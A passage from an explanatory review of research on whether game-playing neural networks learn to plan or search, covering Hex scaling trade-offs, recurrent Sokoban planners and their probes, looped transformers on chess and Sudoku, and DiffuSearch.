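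### Trading training for search

If training can move the benefits of search into a network, more training should reduce the need for search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, always with searches of 64 nodes, and then varied the amount of search used in play. On the 9 × 9 board, a tenfold increase in training computation could make up for about a 15-fold reduction in computation during play, down to a search of a single node.

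At that rate, replacing a 512-node search with a single node would take about 200 times as much training, since 15^2.3 is about 512 and 10^2.3 is about 200. This assumes that the computation per node stays the same, although more training often goes with a larger network. Jones had expected the same improvement in play to need much less computation during play than during training. His explanation for the modest difference is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve the network for all of them.

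The commenter who linked the eight-layer plateau to missing weight sharing saw two ways to reconcile the plateau with this smooth exchange. The exchange might break down once internal look-ahead reaches its limit, or the measured rate might already include the benefit of internal look-ahead, in which case a network that learned to look ahead better would improve the rate. Jones's networks had at most eight layers, so we can't tell from them what happens in deeper ones. We also can't tell from a smooth exchange what the network has learned, because a better pattern recogniser would also need fewer simulations.

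The best balance between network size and search depends on how often the network will play and how much time it has. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) studied AlphaZero on two simpler games, Connect Four and Pentago. If the same trends held for chess, networks up to a hundred times larger would have made better use of AlphaZero's training time. But a smaller network can run more simulations in the same time. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) cites a similar trade-off in language models: a 2024 study found that a smaller model with well-allocated computation at the time of use could beat one 14 times larger on mathematics problems.

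Search during training has a similar trade-off, because longer searches give better targets but leave time for fewer games. Braun trained a controller to give each position as much search as it seemed to need. The resulting targets agreed more closely with those of a deep search, yet the networks trained on them were 60 to 100 Elo points weaker. Braun suggests this may be because targets from very short searches stay close to what the network already outputs, which leaves it little to learn.

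Schultz and colleagues also trained their transformer to carry out the search itself. They converted minimax trees with Stockfish's evaluations into text, and the model learned to write out such a tree before naming its move. In one position, its first estimates favoured a queen move, but after writing out its three best lines one step further, it switched to the only winning move. The model played better when it wrote larger trees. Each new token requires another pass through the same layers, so a longer text also gives the model more serial steps. The model runs this search with its own parameters, but it learned the procedure from worked examples.

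## Do networks that reuse their layers learn to search?

People designed the search procedures used by MuZero and the transformer trained by Schultz and colleagues. A network that can run the same layers repeatedly might develop a search procedure by itself. The forum commenter who linked the plateau in depth to a lack of weight sharing would expect such a network to plan better.

The simplest design of this kind is the looped transformer. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) defines it as a block f of L layers, which the model applies R times:

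h⁰ = Embed(x), h^r = f(h^(r−1)) for r = 1, …, R.

The output comes from the last state, h^R. The effective depth is R × L layers, while the number of parameters stays the same. Each loop needs the output of the one before, so R loops take R times as long as one.

Looping makes a network deeper without making it narrower, whereas the deeper networks in DeepMind's depth experiment had to be narrower. The 8-layer network could have run its layers four times, for 32 serial layers, with the same width and the same 8.4 million parameters. The experiment included no such network. The most detailed evidence comes instead from the puzzle game Sokoban.

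### A recurrent network for Sokoban

In the usual Sokoban benchmark, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner is stuck and the level may be impossible to finish. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) trained a network on this game by reinforcement learning. The network received rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels, but it had no model of the rules, no tree search and no examples of good play.

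The network is a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Each of its layers keeps a memory c, with 32 numbers for every square of the grid, and updates it by

c_new = f · c_old + i · u.

The layer computes the new information u from the board, its own last output and the output of the layer below. The gates f and i, which are between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory stays and how much of u enters. A third gate controls the layer's output. The layer computes u and the gates with convolutions, so information mostly spreads between neighbouring squares, although each layer also receives a summary of the whole grid.

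DRC(D, N) has D layers with different parameters and runs the stack N times before each move, so DRC(3,3) performs nine layers of computation per move. Its memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a calculation it started earlier.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3), which has 2.0 million parameters, solved 99 percent of new levels. A plain convolutional network of almost the same size solved 92 percent, and a residual network with 52.6 million parameters solved 96 percent. An agent that simulated future moves with a learned model solved 84 percent.

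Repeating layers within a move was not essential to this result. Guez and colleagues also tried one layer run nine times, which did worse, and nine different layers run once each. The network with nine different layers learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final score, and it solved 94 percent of harder levels, compared with 91.5 percent for DRC(3,3). Judging by the sizes of the smaller networks, it has about 2.9 million parameters, which may explain its lead. It also still reuses its layers from one move to the next, so it does not remove reuse entirely.

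The researchers then gave trained networks extra time by making them wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The DRC networks solved about 5 percent more of the medium-difficulty levels, although they had not trained with such pauses. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve.

### Reading and changing its plans

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the memory of a DRC(3,3) network. For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player will next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Both probes could also answer "never". They used only the memory's 32 numbers for that square and did far better than probes that used the raw board. When the predictions are drawn on the grid as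 arrows, they form chains from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues next tested whether changing the network's representation of its future moves would change its behaviour, an experiment that researchers have not yet carried out successfully on Leela. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's activations at the squares of the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route.

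| Route changed | Vectors added | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | from trained probes | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| The player's | from random probes | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| A box's | from trained probes | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| A box's | from random probes | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The arrows also show how a plan develops. Several chains grow at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets, which resembles a bidirectional search. In some levels, an early chain follows an obvious but blocked route and later changes to a longer one that works. When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, giving it 15 more runs through its layers, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the same process to individual parts of the memory that hold future moves, and to convolution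 kernels that extend the chains in both directions.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, used standard hard levels instead of hand-made ones. Their box probe predicted more than 90 percent of box moves 50 steps in advance. Changing a box's planned direction changed the actual push in 49.3 percent of cases. The network seldom followed a change that would leave a box stuck, and the figure rose to 82.5 percent when the researchers counted a case as a success if any of the three alternative directions worked. Changing the player's planned direction worked in only 7.1 percent of cases, far less often than in the hand-made levels. On hard levels, the network seems to rely mainly on its plan for the boxes.

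Six waiting steps raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percent, but more than 16 led to a slight drop. The extra time mostly prevented mistakes with the first box. In levels that the network solved only after waiting, it put that box on a target about four steps too early when it did not wait.

The network also creates such delays in normal play by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step slightly reduces its reward. Most circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the network to wait for six steps eliminates about three quarters of these early circles. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improved about 60 percent faster per step during circles than at comparable moments outside them. When they retrained the network with a smaller penalty for waiting, waiting replaced many of the circles.

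### A plan without a clear search

Like Jenner and colleagues, Taufeeque and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing several plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that their network does not do this. Using probes, they could not find a separate value for each plan. The number of waiting steps a level needed also did not correlate with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm.

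Bush and colleagues do call the process search, because the network drops routes that turn out to be blocked. The two groups observed much the same behaviour and differ largely on whether repairing one plan counts as evaluating alternatives. By the definitions used here for chess, the Sokoban results are very strong evidence of look-ahead and weaker evidence of search.

Both groups also report signs of planning in a residual network, whose layers all have different parameters, so the same training can produce plans without weight sharing. Repeated layers seem to make planning easier to learn, or to reduce the number of parameters needed.

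Repetition also doesn't guarantee a procedure that works at any length. Taufeeque and colleagues adapted their network's output to let it play on larger grids, then tested it on long zigzag corridors that need no clever choices. The network solved grids up to 15 × 15 but failed on larger ones, no matter how much time it had.

### Running a chess network for longer

In the closest chess experiment, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (*Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, 2021) trained convolutional networks on 600,000 easy Lichess puzzles, rated below 1,385, and tested them on 100,000 harder ones. The networks had to output only the first move of each solution. The recurrent networks repeated one block of four layers, while the feedforward networks used a new block each time. Both had effective depths of 84 to 100 layers, which corresponds to 20 to 24 repetitions.

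The recurrent networks solved more of the harder puzzles, and improved further with more repetitions than in training. But Schwarzschild and colleagues describe these gains as modest compared with those on two other tasks. In the first, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved about half of the 13 × 13 ones with the usual 20 repetitions, and over 70 percent with five more. In the second, networks tracked whether the number of ones so far in a string of bits was odd or even, and extra repetitions raised accuracy on longer strings from around a third to over 90 percent.

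The recurrent chess networks also did better than the feedforward ones on new puzzles of the same difficulty as the training set, at 92 percent against 84. This part of their advantage probably has little to do with planning further ahead. At a width of 512, each four-layer block has about 9.4 million parameters, so a feedforward network with 20 blocks has about 189 million. That is a lot for 600,000 puzzles, and the feedforward network may have overfitted more.

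In one example, the network gives every square the same confidence after the first repetition. By the fifteenth, it favours a queen check on h2 and several moves by the rook on d8. Later repetitions settle on the rook and then on its destination. The network may be comparing the rook and queen moves, but it could also be collecting evidence for each without following either line. Leela's layers, which don't share weights, approach the final answer less gradually. When Sandmann and colleagues read out its policy after each layer, the ranking of moves was almost uncorrelated with the final ranking until the last few layers.

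### When extra repetitions stop helping

Recurrent networks can also get worse if they run for too long. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this overthinking and introduces two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, feeds the original problem into every repetition so that the network cannot lose it. The second is to run the network for a random number of repetitions during training, then reward it for improving the result over a further random number. This discourages procedures that work only at, say, the thirtieth repetition.

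With both changes, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes with at most 30 repetitions solved 97 percent of 59 × 59 mazes. On chess puzzles slightly harder than those in training, the changes improved accuracy by 4 percent. Networks without both changes lost accuracy after about 70 repetitions, whereas the new ones held steady. So running the improved chess network for longer did no harm, but it did not let the network solve much harder puzzles, as the maze network had solved much larger mazes.

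This difference may come from how the tasks measure difficulty. A larger maze needs more of the same local steps, such as blocking off dead ends, but a chess puzzle's rating depends on how often people fail it. A hard puzzle may have a short solution with a surprising first move, and repeating the layers more times does not help to find it. Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

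Ordinary transformers have the same trouble with hard puzzles. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) describes pretrained models further trained on only easy chess puzzles. On puzzles rated above 2000, they did about as well as before, or slightly worse. The paper also warns that puzzles easy for people can be hard for models.

### Newer looped transformers

Labovich (2026), in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, studied when a loop settles into a stable state that still depends properly on the problem, using small looped transformers trained on chess, sudoku and the bit-counting task. Without recall, the input affects only the starting state. Labovich proves that such a network can settle into only countably many states, and that these cannot depend strongly on the input. Combining recall with normalising the loop's output can give stable answers that also vary smoothly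 with the problem. Performance on all three tasks followed these predictions. These results explain why some loops fail, but a stable loop could still be refining patterns instead of following moves.

The clearest recent figures for very long runs come from Sudoku. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports how the looped transformer InfiLoop and two earlier models performed on difficult puzzles without being retrained for the longer runs.

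| Layers run | InfiLoop, puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| 936 | 86.5 |
| 1,872 | 90.9 |
| 3,744 | 92.4 |
| 24,960 | 92.7 |

The first doubling adds 4.4 points and the second adds 1.5. Running almost seven times as many layers after that adds only 0.3. TRM, one of the earlier models, reached 83.65 percent after 24,960 layers, less than InfiLoop reached after 936. So what the block has learned can matter more than how often it runs.

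Work on language models suggests a similar limit. According to *There Is No Free Loop* (2026), large looped models benefit from extra loops within the range of depths used in training. On synthetic reasoning tasks, a block of k layers run L times nearly matches a network of k × L different layers. That would make looping a good way to save parameters, but it gives little reason to expect a looped chess network to far outperform an ordinary one of the same depth and width.

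### Predicting future boards

DiffuSearch also shares weights, because it uses the same transformer each time it fills in more of its line of future moves and boards. Ye and colleagues compared it with transformers of the same design and size (8 layers and 7 million parameters). The figures below are for models trained on 100,000 games.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
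|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 1467 | 20.8 | 36.6 |
| Action-value transformer | 1521 | 24.3 | 39.8 |
| Policy and value transformers with 100 search simulations | 1469 | 20.7 | 38.1 |
| DiffuSearch | 1995 | 58.5 | 48.7 |

DiffuSearch's lead of more than 500 points over the player with tree search is less impressive than it looks, because the tree search hardly worked. It added only 2 points to the plain transformer, whereas search added 566 to Leela's policy in DeepMind's tournament. The value network that guided the tree search was poor, rated only 1078 when it chose moves by itself.

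The comparison with the plain transformer is also uneven. For each training position, DiffuSearch learns from four Stockfish moves and three future boards, while the plain transformer learns from one move. During play, DiffuSearch processes a sequence of 328 tokens up to 20 times, while the plain transformer processes 88 tokens once, so DiffuSearch performs up to about 75 times as many token updates.

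More telling evidence comes from changing the future lines in the training data. In these tests, all networks trained on 10,000 games.

| Future in the training data | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 22.1 |
| Random moves and unrelated boards | 22.7 |
| Random moves and the boards they lead to | 39.5 |
| Stockfish's moves and the boards they lead to | 41.3 |

Almost all of the benefit remains when the later moves are random, as long as the boards follow from those moves. A minimax search depends on good replies, so DiffuSearch seems to gain mostly from learning how moves change the board, and much less from examining the best line. Its predicted boards were also often wrong in this small experiment. The first predicted board matched the move before it in only 37 percent of cases. With 100,000 games, that figure rose to 99 percent, so the larger model may make more use of its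 predictions.

Ye and colleagues found that adding rounds improved accuracy only modestly compared with adding layers. Accuracy fell when a model predicted longer lines than those it was trained on. A model trained on lines of up to four moves matched Stockfish on 37.0 percent of boards when it predicted four moves, but on 32.7 percent when it predicted eight. Separate models trained for each length avoided this drop, but their accuracy rose only from 41.3 percent with four moves to 41.7 percent with eight.

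### From Sokoban to chess

The kind of plan found in the DRC suits Sokoban. Only the player moves anything, so a single arrow on each square can describe a whole solution, which remains valid until the player changes it. In chess, the opponent can invalidate a plan on the next ply, so a sound plan needs an answer to each good reply, which one set of arrows cannot express. The number of possible sequences also grows faster in chess, with about 810,000 for four plies compared with at most 4⁴ = 256 for four Sokoban moves.

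A bad push in Sokoban may do its damage dozens of steps later, so training strongly rewards planning before the first push. The network can spread this planning over many steps because the board changes only when it acts and, unlike the chess networks described here, it keeps its memory from one step to the next. Over 30 steps, DRC(3,3) runs 270 layers in sequence.

The studies also hold different things equal, which affects how well each can isolate the effect of weight sharing. The parameter counts for DRC(9,1) and the recurrent chess networks are estimates.

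| Comparison | Parameters | Computation per move | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guez and colleagues: DRC(3,3) and plain convolutional network | equal, about 2 million | different | equal |
| Guez and colleagues: DRC(3,3) and DRC(9,1) | 2.0 and 2.9 million | nearly equal | equal |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues: recurrent and feedforward | about 10 and 189 million | equal at the same depth | equal |
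| Ye and colleagues: DiffuSearch and plain transformer | equal, 7 million | up to 75 times more for DiffuSearch | same positions, more labels for DiffuSearch |

None of these comparisons matches all three, and none can if sharing the layers is the only change. At the same depth and width, a looped network has fewer parameters than an ordinary one, and widening it to make up the difference increases its computation. A fair test on chess would therefore compare each looped network with two ordinary ones, one with the same number of parameters and one with the same depth and width. If the looped network beat both on long winning lines but not on short ones, weight sharing would be the likely reason.
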